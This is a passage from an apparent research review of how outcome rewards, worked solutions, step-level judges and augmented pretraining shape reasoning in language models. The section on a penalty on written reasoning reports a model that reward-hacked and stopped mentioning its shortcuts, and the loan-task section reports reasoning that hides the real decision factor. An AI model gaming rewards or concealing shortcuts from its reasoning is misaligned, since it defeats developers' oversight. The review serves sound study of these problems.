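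Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' responses:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that has failed
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller parts
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama even before reinforcement learning. As Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that contained these behaviours. After the same reinforcement learning as before, the fine-tuned Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance.

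Llama did just as well when all the example solutions had wrong answers but still displayed the behaviours. Seeing a solver check a result and try again was enough, and Llama could then learn from outcome reward when doing so helps. Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at 30 to 35% accuracy, so extra length did not explain the improvement.

Gandhi and colleagues also tried to teach Llama the behaviours using general mathematical text. Backtracking and verification were uncommon in a sample of 200,000 documents from two mathematics collections. The researchers selected web documents that contained the four behaviours, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning, Llama again performed about as well as Qwen. A version trained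 on the same amount of mathematics with few of these behaviours improved much less.

These results give some support to both parts of the hypothesis. The text a model learns from can leave out useful kinds of thinking, which leaves outcome reward with little to reinforce. But once these behaviours are present, rewarding the right answer can be enough to develop them. The evidence comes from two small models and mostly from one game, so other tasks may depend on different behaviours.

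After Llama had learned all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining, the two that most resemble planning. This may be because trying combinations and checking them works well in Countdown. When the examples combined backtracking with only subgoal setting or only backward chaining, that second behaviour persisted through training. Rewarding only the final answer reinforces whatever helps on the training task, which need not include much planning.

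Other researchers have also succeeded by supplying the missing behaviours. In *ThinkTuning*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model of the same size comment on some of the learner's attempts during GRPO, which improved on plain GRPO by about two to four percentage points on three difficult benchmarks. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues combined demonstrations of reasoning with a reward for correct answers and another for exploration. A larger Llama model improved by 23% on MATH-500. The trained models began to backtrack and check their work even when the exploration reward simply encouraged more steps.

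### Learning to check steps without step labels

Outcome reward can also teach a model to find mistakes in individual steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues showed this in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), using models that judge other models' solutions. The judge reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, so its marks for the steps don't affect the reward.

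For example, one proposed solution evaluates 0 raised to an enormous power as 1, on the grounds that any positive integer to the power of 0 is 1. The rule is true, but the solution swaps the base and the exponent. A judge that detects this mistake will probably reject the answer and earn the reward. GRPO then reinforces the judge's whole response, including the part that identified the mistake.

Fan and colleagues tested the judges on ProcessBench, which requires a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. After training on 3,200 solutions labeled only as right or wrong, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower with prompting alone (79.4 and 79.3), while OpenAI's older o1-mini scored higher (87.9).

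Written reasoning was essential to the gain from training. In a comparison using another version of the model, training raised the ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when the judge could reason first, but by only 0.7 when it had to output the labels directly. Two earlier methods that learned step scores from outcome labels without written reasoning scored 45.3 and 41.5, despite using 197,000 solutions.

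Fan and colleagues also derived a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about which steps are correct:

- information about the steps ≥ A − B − C

Here A is the uncertainty about whether the solution is right before the judge starts reasoning, B is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate, and C is the uncertainty that would remain even if the correctness of every step were known. If half the solutions are right and the judge can't tell which before reasoning, A is 1 bit. If the judge is right 90% of the time, B is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, C is usually small, say 0.1 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. Locating the first mistake among ten steps can take more than three bits, so the bound alone doesn't explain the high scores. It does identify conditions that help.

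The experiments fit those conditions. The average improvement was only 2.5 to 5.4 points in tasks where an AI agent searches the web or uses tools. Success in these tasks depends less directly on whether each step is valid, because the agent can also fail by leaving something out. The starting model also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved at predicting whether a solution was right, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. A related model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both.

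The study shows that a reward based only on the outcome can improve a model's attention to steps if checking them helps it earn the reward. It doesn't show that R1-Zero learned to find its own mistakes in the same way, because judging a solution is a different task from producing one.

### Written reasoning that the model no longer uses

Checking doesn't always help, and a trained model can keep writing reasoning that it no longer needs. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to reason about loan applications and then approve or deny them. The reward depended on a hidden rule based on an attribute such as the applicant's nationality. When the trained model had to decide without writing any reasoning, most of its decisions were still right, and its accuracy fell only slightly.

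The model had apparently learned to apply the rule in a single forward pass. It kept writing out reasoning because GRPO and similar methods reinforce all the text in a successful attempt, including text that did not contribute to the decision, and because there was no penalty for length.

Such text can also be misleading. When the hidden rule was to approve applicants with a negative net income, the model was unlikely to write down such an odd rule. If it mentioned income, it tended to treat a high income as a reason to approve, which led to wrong decisions. Reasoning that left out income was therefore more likely to earn the reward, even though income determined the right decision.

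The loan task is much easier than a competition problem, because the model can decide without any intermediate steps. In Fan and colleagues' terms, little uncertainty remains for the reasoning to remove. A model can't discard its written steps so easily when a problem needs more sequential computation than a forward pass allows. This fits the results of Cui and colleagues' noise experiment on school mathematics.

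The experiment therefore doesn't cast much doubt on R1-Zero's AIME results, but it is a reason not to treat words like "wait" as proof of reflection. A model can also check its results without saying so. Late in Gandhi and colleagues' training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of verification phrases would have missed that it was still checking its results.

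### What the successes had in common

In all the successful cases, the models could write before answering, and the feedback was hard to exploit. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because the model being trained can learn to exploit their errors. Guo and colleagues observed that when DeepSeek used one to reward helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on programming contest problems fell.

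The successful models also started with useful skills. DeepSeek's early models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful gains on AIME, and their longer responses became repetitive. DeepSeek attributes this to the models' limited capacity. But Qwen2-Math-7B later improved with the same kind of training, as did the much smaller Qwen model in Countdown, so what a model has already learned seems to matter as well as its size.

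The role of graded difficulty is less clear. DeepSeek's mathematics problems ranged from regional contests to international Olympiads, and Ran-Milo and colleagues showed in controlled experiments that easy problems can help with hard ones. Problems may not need to be strictly ordered from easy to hard, as long as the model solves some of them only some of the time. When many problems were unsolved, Cai and colleagues avoided training only on those.

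Under these conditions, outcome reward greatly improved reasoning without anyone grading the steps. However, every model that improved had seen worked reasoning, either in its training text or in examples given before or during reinforcement learning, so none of these experiments shows that rewarding answers can produce such reasoning without that exposure.

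## Training on worked reasoning and rewarding individual steps

If a model has already been trained on some worked reasoning, rewarding only its final answers can improve it a great deal. It might improve further with more worked reasoning or feedback on each step. Training on worked reasoning gives the model correct steps to imitate, while step rewards grade the steps it writes itself. Early papers often grouped both methods as "process-based" training.

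### Worked solutions to school mathematics

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems with solutions written by people. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In an early comparison of training methods, a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved 20.6% of the test problems after training on the full solutions, but only 5.2% after training to give the answer directly.

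In this comparison, the second model saw no steps in training and had no room to write any during the test. It presumably also lost its calculator, which filled in the result whenever a model wrote a calculation in a special format. The drop therefore shows that worked solutions and room to write help when combined, but not how much each contributes.

Cobbe and colleagues also estimated, by extending the trend in their results, that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems after training on their solutions. *TinyGSM* (2023) described a model with 1.3 billion parameters, over seven million times fewer, that solved 68.2%. It had trained on synthetic problems with solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote as short Python programs. When a second model chose among its attempts, it solved 81.5%. More worked solutions, in a format that left the arithmetic to a computer, had produced a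 result that seemed to require a far larger model under the 2021 trend.

A fairer test of the training signal lets both models write out their reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran such a test with a 70-billion-parameter model in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). One version trained on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. The other was given only five worked examples, in its prompt. It generated 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. In the test, each version generated 96 solutions to a problem and gave the most common answer.

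The version trained on human solutions got 22.3% of the problems wrong, and the version trained on its own successes got 23.5% wrong. The second version needed only a few tokens of human-supplied information per problem, while the first needed hundreds.

The two models differed more in their reasoning. Annotators checked solutions that had reached the right answer and found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of those from the model trained on human solutions and 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

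The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. When both had to agree, the outcome-trained model's error rate was 7.9%, compared with 4.8% for the other model. When one was enough, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%. The outcome-trained model did worse by either standard, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

These results give the hypothesis limited support. Rewarding the answer left more flaws in the reasoning, but the flaws lowered accuracy only slightly. The sounder reasoning also didn't clearly transfer to new material. On pre-algebra problems from another collection, all the models got 60 to 70% wrong, with no noticeable pattern by type of training.

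### Judges that grade each step

Uesato and colleagues tested step rewards separately. Annotators marked the first serious mistake, if any, in each of 1,560 solutions. The researchers trained one judge model on these marks to predict whether the steps so far were correct, and a second only on whether each solution's final answer was right. They then used the judges to choose which of the original model's solutions, or which individual steps, to train it on next.

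| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions chosen by the answer-trained judge | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then own solutions chosen by the answer-trained judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then own steps chosen by the step-trained judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

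In the last three rows, the judge also helped choose the final answer in the test, which accounts for much of the improvement. The judge trained on final answers worked as well as the one trained on step labels. Its scores for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the right-or-wrong labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the judge than working out the answer internally. The same explanation fits Fan and colleagues' 2026 judges, which learned to find mistakes from right-or-wrong labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that it may not hold outside mathematics, because a bad step is less likely to spoil the result there.

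The best-known evidence for step labels came from OpenAI a year later. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels on steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH competition problems. They trained a judge based on GPT-4 to predict the labels, then scored each solution by multiplying the judge's probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would score 0.405.

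For each of 500 test problems, another GPT-4-based model wrote 1,860 solutions, and the judge picked the one with the highest score. Its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. A judge trained on final answers did worse, and the gap widened as the number of solutions grew. Lightman and colleagues also tested the judges on questions from recent exams that the models couldn't have seen, with 100 solutions to each question:

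| Exam | Questions | Step-trained judge | Answer-trained judge | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On the three AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, the judge trained on final answers did worse than taking the most common answer.

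Part of its trouble was bad labels. The program that produced them checked only the final answer, so it marked a solution as correct even if the reasoning was wrong. The two judges had also trained on different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which three judges trained on identical solutions, with the large step-trained judge standing in for the human labelers:

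- One judge learned which steps were correct, up to the first mistake.
- Another got a single label for each solution, "correct" only if the large judge approved every step.
- The third got a single label based on the final answer.

The second judge did better than the third, so giving credit to solutions that reached the right answer by luck did some harm. The first did better than both, so marking where a mistake occurs helps even when the labels for whole solutions are accurate. Lightman and colleagues consider the second judge the more relevant comparison, although the third is closer to what "outcome reward" normally means.

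"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes its apparent conflict with the results of Uesato and colleagues to scale. In its data, a small number of solutions with step labels was about as useful as a large number with answer labels, and the advantage of step labels grew with the amount of data.

However, the study never used the judges to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it shows that step labels can produce a better judge of finished work but doesn't show that step rewards make a model reason better. The judge can only choose among solutions the other model has already written. In one case, it picked out a correct simplification of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which the other model managed only once in a thousand attempts because it had to guess which identities would help.

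Labelers could also mark a correct step "positive" if it made progress or "neutral" if it didn't. In the first phase of the project, they built solutions one step at a time and sometimes got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made almost no progress. Yet the judge's accuracy was nearly the same whether neutral steps counted as good (78.2%) or bad (77.4%). So the judge probably succeeded mainly by spotting errors, and it gained little from telling useful steps from merely correct ones, the distinction that matters most for planning.

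### What replaced human step labels

Large collections of human step labels are no longer central to training reasoning models. Since DeepSeek-R1, the usual method has been reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which needs no learned judge. Developers who want feedback on steps can estimate it by completing a solution many times from each point. They can also train a judge, as Fan and colleagues did with 3,200 right-or-wrong labels instead of 800,000 step labels.

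Lightman and colleagues' 500 test problems became the MATH-500 benchmark. Zhang and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model, trained with outcome reward, scored 84.4% on it without a judge to choose among 1,860 attempts. Later models may have improved partly because they had seen more competition mathematics, including discussions of these problems.

Training on worked solutions has lasted better, often as preparation for reinforcement learning. Stronger models, rather than people, now often write the solutions, as in the experiments by Gandhi and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues. Researchers have also paid more attention to what the solutions leave out.

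### Solutions that include false starts

A textbook solution usually goes straight to the answer and omits abandoned ideas. *REL: Working Out Is All You Need* (Simonds, Lau and Bandi, 2024) proposed that this omission was why most language models didn't explore problems as OpenAI's o1 did. The idea resembles MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project, but the paper applied it to mathematics and needed only 100 examples.

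The researchers started with recordings of someone thinking aloud while solving problems from the AIME, the high-school math competition that DeepSeek later used to track R1-Zero's progress. In one problem, about a frog jumping along a row of lily pads, the solver first assumes the row has only three pads, notices the mistake, looks for a simple method and considers working backwards. Language models then expanded the transcripts, and people edited them. When the solver had made a mistake, the final version kept it and added a remark such as "Ah, I see I've made a mistake here" before the correct reasoning.

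Simonds and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on these solutions and, for comparison, on the official ones:

| Training examples | Accuracy on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| None | 6.66% |
| 1,000 official solutions | 5.56% |
| 100 solutions with the thinking included | 18.89% |

The exam has 30 problems, and each figure is an average over three runs. The improvement from 6.66% to 18.89% is therefore 17 right answers out of 90 instead of 6, a large effect on a small test. The larger GPT-4o improved from 12% to 22.22% with the same 100 examples.

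The experiment doesn't show that the false starts were responsible for the improvement. After training on the new solutions, the model wrote an average of 2,152 tokens per problem, up from 826. Training on official solutions made responses shorter, and Simonds and colleagues suspect this is why it didn't help. Length alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because Llama learned little when Gandhi and colleagues gave it meaningless text as long as the useful examples. One of the models that expanded the transcripts was o1-mini, so GPT-4o mini may also have learned patterns from an existing reasoning model.

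Some kinds of mistakes were worth including, but leaving in the solver's algebra slips made the models worse in preliminary tests, because they began to make errors in calculations they had previously got right. A model can learn to reconsider when it sees a wrong idea followed by a correction, but it may just learn to make similar errors if the slip is left uncorrected.

GPT-4o then generated more examples, while another model with access to the official answers checked its work and gave hints when it found a mistake. GPT-4o had to keep its original working, note the mistake and continue from there. If two rounds of hints failed, GPT-4o received the full solution and had to write it up as though it had found the solution itself. Three rounds of this training raised accuracy to 27.78%, compared with 44.6% for o1.

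The extra rounds made the model check itself more often but didn't lead it to new strategies. It tried solving a simpler version of a problem, or using trial and error, only if the human examples had done so. A three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on similar material learned even less of substance. When asked how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry", it listed several approaches, spelled out the word, counted two Rs instead of three, and then checked its count twice.

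These results support the complaint that ordinary solutions leave out useful thinking, and they suggest that a few examples can supply some of it. They don't show that people have to write out the missing thinking. R1-Zero later scored 77.9% on the same exam after training with outcome reward and no fine-tuning on solutions of this kind, although that training took millions of attempts.

### Learning to recover from errors

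Imitation has another weakness when a model uses tools, because tools can return unexpected results. *KnowCoder-A1* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions by querying a large database of facts. The model writes its reasoning, sends a query, reads the result and chooses its next step. A query may contain an error or return nothing.

Earlier systems learned from examples that researchers built by splitting a correct database query into steps, so every step works the first time. According to the paper, models trained this way often struggle when a query fails, because the examples never show what to do next. Teacher forcing in general has the same weakness.

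The examples also teach only one of several good ways to reach an answer. For a question about a high school, a model trained on fixed examples may look up the database's label for "type of place" and filter by it, even when it could pick the only school from a short list of candidates.

KnowCoder-A1 was trained in two stages. In the first, the researchers encouraged other language models to answer the questions by trial and error, and kept attempts that reached a right answer supported by the query results. KnowCoder-A1 learned from these attempts, which could include failed queries and their corrections. In the second stage, it made its own attempts and was trained with GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, using a reward based on the answer. The standard for earning the reward became stricter as training went on.

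The model scored 80.5% on GrailQA, a standard test, after training on about 6,700 examples, a twelfth as many as the previous best system of this kind had used. The score was a relative improvement of 3.3%, and the improvement was as high as 11.1% on questions about parts of the database that training hadn't covered. The researchers report that the model learned to recover from errors and try different routes.

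This is a good argument against relying on error-free examples, but it doesn't clearly show that outcome reward works better than worked steps, because KnowCoder-A1 had better examples to imitate as well as a different reward. The examples in its first stage included mistakes and their corrections, like the false starts in Simonds and colleagues' solutions, so the model had already seen how to respond to errors. Reinforcement learning then let it practise on its own mistakes.

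### When the written steps are irrelevant

All these methods are based on the assumption that intermediate text helps because of its content. In 2025 Stechly and colleagues tested this assumption with mazes. They trained transformers to write a log of how A*, a standard search algorithm, searched the maze, and then to write the path. This worked much better than training on the path alone, but models trained on correct logs sometimes wrote an invalid log and still gave a correct path.

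The researchers then paired each maze with an unrelated log. Models trained on these mismatched examples found paths about as well as models trained on the right logs, and did better in some tests on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

A log from a different maze can't contain partial results for the maze being solved, so it must help in some other way. It may give the model extra tokens for hidden computation, like the filler tokens in Pfau and colleagues' experiments. The model might also learn general facts about mazes or searches by predicting these logs, then apply them when it writes the path. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, an improvement after training on worked steps would not show that the model had learned to reason as the steps describe.

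The content of the written steps sometimes matters. In Kim and Suzuki's parity experiments, room for intermediate steps was not enough, and Gandhi and colleagues' examples could have wrong answers but had to show habits such as checking and backtracking. Steps may need to be exact when later steps depend on their values, but only roughly right when they are there to show a general habit. In the maze experiments, the steps do not seem to have needed to be about the right problem.

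### A penalty on written reasoning

If a model's written steps can differ from the computation that produces its answer, rewarding better-looking steps may change only the text. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run in which this seems to have happened. The model sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. A penalty meant to discourage this had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

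Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, language associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 later, assuming the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts. It would have left 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 later, so the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Hacking-related language fell much further than that, so the model presumably also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

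In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, such language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made such language disappear, although it comes from one small run that wasn't part of any released model. The figures don't show whether the penalty also caused the rise in hacking.

The risk is probably smaller when a model needs its written steps. A model that can't multiply 37 by 48 without writing out the partial products, 296 and 1480, gets better at the calculation when it is rewarded for getting them right. But a model can exploit a weak test without first writing that it intends to, so penalizing such statements doesn't prevent the exploit. Uesato and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2022, when they noted that outside mathematics, undesirable behaviour can lead to a highly rated result.

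## Adding the missing thinking to pretraining text

Worked solutions and step rewards usually come late in training, after a model has trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text. Some researchers think the problem starts with that text, because most of it records people's conclusions but not how they reached them. If they are right, the remedy is to change pretraining.

### The argument from finished text

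Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, a later version of *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, call most internet text "passive data". It results from human reasoning but doesn't include the reasoning. They illustrate the difference with two ways of teaching multiplication:

- answers only: 2 × 5 = 10; 3 × 4 = 12; 5 × 7 = 35
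- with the reasoning: 2 × 5 = 5 + 5 = 10; 3 × 4 = 4 + (4 + 4) = 12; 5 × 7 = (7 + 7) + (7 + 7) + 7 = 35

A model can memorize the first list, or find a shortcut that works only for similar numbers. The second list presents multiplication as repeated addition, which works for any whole numbers.

Han and colleagues also make the stronger claim that next-token prediction on such text may leave models in a "local minimum", with reasoning habits that later reinforcement learning can't easily improve on. They offer three experiments in support.

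In the first, six models from 2024 had to write simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the rules and some examples in the prompt. In one language, OpenAI's o1 wrote correct programs for printing two-letter words about 65% of the time after seeing ten examples, while no other model exceeded 13%. Even o1 almost never wrote a program that could sort five items. The models' programming skill transferred poorly, but the test doesn't show that pretraining was the cause. The best model, o1, had also started with ordinary pretraining, followed by extensive reinforcement learning.

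The second experiment used the game of Go on a small board. A network trained only by reinforcement learning always beat one trained on the games of 100 top players. It also beat networks that had learned from those games and then had reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from their original style of play. It won 66% of the time when the penalty was weaker and 92% when it was stronger. The penalty therefore caused much of the handicap. Han and colleagues accept that both kinds of network could reach the same best strategy with unlimited training and no penalty.

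In the third experiment, the language model Qwen 1.5B had to pick from a list the vector perpendicular to a given one. Reinforcement learning alone raised its test accuracy from 89% to 93%. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on questions and answers, it reached 100% on the training questions but only 80% on new ones. It had learned to answer at once, so it wrote no steps for reinforcement learning to improve. Answer-only training can evidently make later training less effective. But both versions had the same pretraining, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether pretraining on ordinary text does similar damage.

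Han and colleagues propose replacing next-token pretraining with reinforcement learning from scratch. But an untrained model finds rewards only by chance. A random string of five tokens matches a particular answer about once in 10^23 attempts when the vocabulary has 40,000 tokens, compared with once in 100,000 when it has ten. They would therefore start with synthetic games that use few symbols, then gradually add symbols and difficulty. To move to language, they would keep the network's middle layers and adapt the layers that handle input and output. They also want to store knowledge in a separate memory, so that the reasoning network works on only a little text at a time.

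They haven't trained a language model this way, and they acknowledge that the method could be too expensive or that skills learned in games might not transfer.

### What ordinary text already contains

However, plenty of text already includes reasoning. Textbooks derive their results, court opinions argue for their conclusions, and people on forums correct one another. In the theory of reinforcement learning after next-token prediction, even a small share of worked examples was enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

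In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how much pretraining on ordinary text a model needs before it can learn from rewards for correct final answers. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. After 4 billion tokens, rewarding final answers raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. After 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone worked about as well as fine-tuning the model on one worked solution per problem and then applying reinforcement learning. Some runs on the earliest copies failed to improve, and the reported figures leave those out.

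Reinforcement learning helped less on the harder MATH problems. Pretraining on an additional 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

These experiments also cast doubt on the idea that pretraining traps models in a local minimum. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained copies, the model solved more problems both in one attempt and in 32. Success over 32 attempts fell only when they had first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. At least in this small model, it seems to have been fine-tuning, not pretraining, that narrowed the range of solutions. In chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models pretrained on more tokens improved faster during reinforcement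 learning. If pretraining trapped models, more of it should have slowed their improvement. Starting with reinforcement learning could still work better, but both results suggest that ordinary pretraining helps more than it hinders.

A narrower version of the complaint still holds, because most published reasoning, like textbook solutions, leaves out the false starts. Gandhi and colleagues found little backtracking or checking even in mathematical text. The missing part is mostly the search for a solution, and researchers have tried to add it in three ways.

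### Writing thoughts for existing passages

The simplest remedy is to have a language model read a passage and write the thinking that might have led to it, then add that thinking to the training text. Training then continues with ordinary next-token prediction.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) call their version Reasoning CPT (continual pretraining) in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*. One of their passages contains an algebra lemma about three number systems, F, E and K, each inside the next. A number is algebraic over a system if it solves a polynomial equation with coefficients from that system. According to the lemma, any number algebraic over F is also algebraic over E. The published proof is just "This is immediate from the definitions."

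The generated thought starts with the definition and a bad reason, that the coefficients also lie in K. It then checks whether the result follows and gives the right reason, that the coefficients lie in E. The training example consists of this thought followed by the original lemma and proof.

Ishibashi and colleagues added the missing thoughts to 150,000 scientific passages and 150,000 legal ones. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on each set with and without the thoughts, then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

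| Additional training | All subjects | Science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 64.0% |
| Legal text | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| Legal text with thoughts | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| Scientific text | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Scientific text with thoughts | 69.1% | 69.4% |

Training on legal text with added thoughts improved science scores more than training on scientific text without them, so the models probably learned a way of working from the thoughts as well as facts. Adding thoughts more than doubled the length of the text, from 36.8 million to 85.8 million tokens for the scientific set, but the models trained with thoughts still did better when the researchers compared models after equal numbers of training tokens.

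The model that generated the thoughts was no larger than the model trained on them. But it was Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, so it could have passed on behaviour from that tuning. The test prompts also included example thoughts between special markers, and only the models trained on thoughts had been trained on that format.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported much larger gains from a much larger experiment in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*. They trained two eight-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary documents, and the second on about a third as many documents, each followed by an expert-style analysis. The first model scored 19.2% on GSM8K and the second scored 50.1%. After both were trained on 350,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they scored 1.0% and 35.2% on the 2024 AIME, a high-school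 mathematics competition.

The two models were trained on the same number of tokens but did not use the same total compute. Writing the analyses took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. By a common rule of thumb, training an eight-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes roughly 11,000 GPU-hours on the same chips, so writing the analyses took more compute than the training. Wang and colleagues estimate that their method cuts the training tokens needed for a given performance by a factor of three. The compute used to write the analyses roughly cancels that saving, unless developers reuse the analyses for several models.

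A strong teacher may also explain much of the gain. The analyses came from Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model with far more training than either model that learned from them. In a separate experiment, a three-billion-parameter Llama model did better on most tests when trained on thoughts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model than on thoughts from a seven-billion-parameter one, so a bigger teacher is not always better. But both of those teachers had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so even the smaller one could pass on reasoning patterns from a much stronger model.

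### Inferring thoughts in rounds

A model that could infer the missing thoughts for itself would depend less on a teacher. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat the thought behind a passage as an unobserved variable, Z, and the passage as the observed result, X. They use a version of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating the unobserved values and refitting the model to them:

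1. GPT-4o-mini writes thoughts for a small starting set of text.
2. The model trains on this set with some thoughts before their passages and others after. The first order teaches it to use a thought, and the second teaches it to infer one.
3. For each passage in a larger set, the model proposes four thoughts, and a program chooses one at random, favouring those with higher weights.
4. A new copy of the original model trains on the passages with the chosen thoughts, then returns to step 3.

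The weight of a thought is:

- weight = p(Z) × p(X given Z) ÷ q(Z given X)

Here p(Z) is the probability that the model would generate the thought before seeing the passage, p(X given Z) is the probability of the passage after that thought, and q(Z given X) is the probability of proposing the thought after seeing the passage. All three also depend on the earlier text.

The formula gives a low weight to a "thought" that simply copies the passage. Such a thought makes the passage almost certain, but it is easy to propose with the passage in view and very hard to guess beforehand. In a simplified example, two thoughts have the same q, 0.04. The first has p(Z) = 0.02 and makes the passage 10% probable, so its weight is 0.05. The second has p(Z) = 0.01 but makes the passage 50% probable, so its weight is 0.125. The program would choose the second 71% of the time.

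Ruan and colleagues tested the idea on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They began with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini alone, and gave every model in the comparison 8 billion tokens of training:

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of mathematical web text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of such text, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| The 480 million tokens, paraphrased with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
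| The 480 million tokens, with separate thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, so the third row shows how much a stronger writer can contribute without separate thoughts. The stronger writer accounts for most of the gain on MATH. The remaining six points came from separating the thoughts from the text and pairing each thought with its passage.

The researchers then ran the full procedure on 1.92 billion tokens, using GPT-4o-mini only for a starting set of 240 million. Accuracy on MATH rose through three rounds, and through a fourth when they fine-tuned each model before testing it. The gains between rounds can't come from GPT-4o-mini, because every round after the start used the model's own thoughts. The resulting models also beat one trained on raw text for the same number of tokens, although that comparison leaves out the compute used to generate four thoughts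 per passage.

The method had limits even at this scale. Without fine-tuning, GSM8K scores fell over successive rounds, perhaps because so much mathematical text made the model worse at everyday language. Each thought also belongs to a passage of about eight sentences, and Ruan and colleagues point out that such local thoughts may not capture how people plan a research paper or a novel.

### Rewarding thoughts that help predict the text

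The third remedy is to let the model write a thought before the next token and reward it if the thought helps it predict that token. The text provides the right answers, so this kind of reinforcement learning needs no collection of problems.

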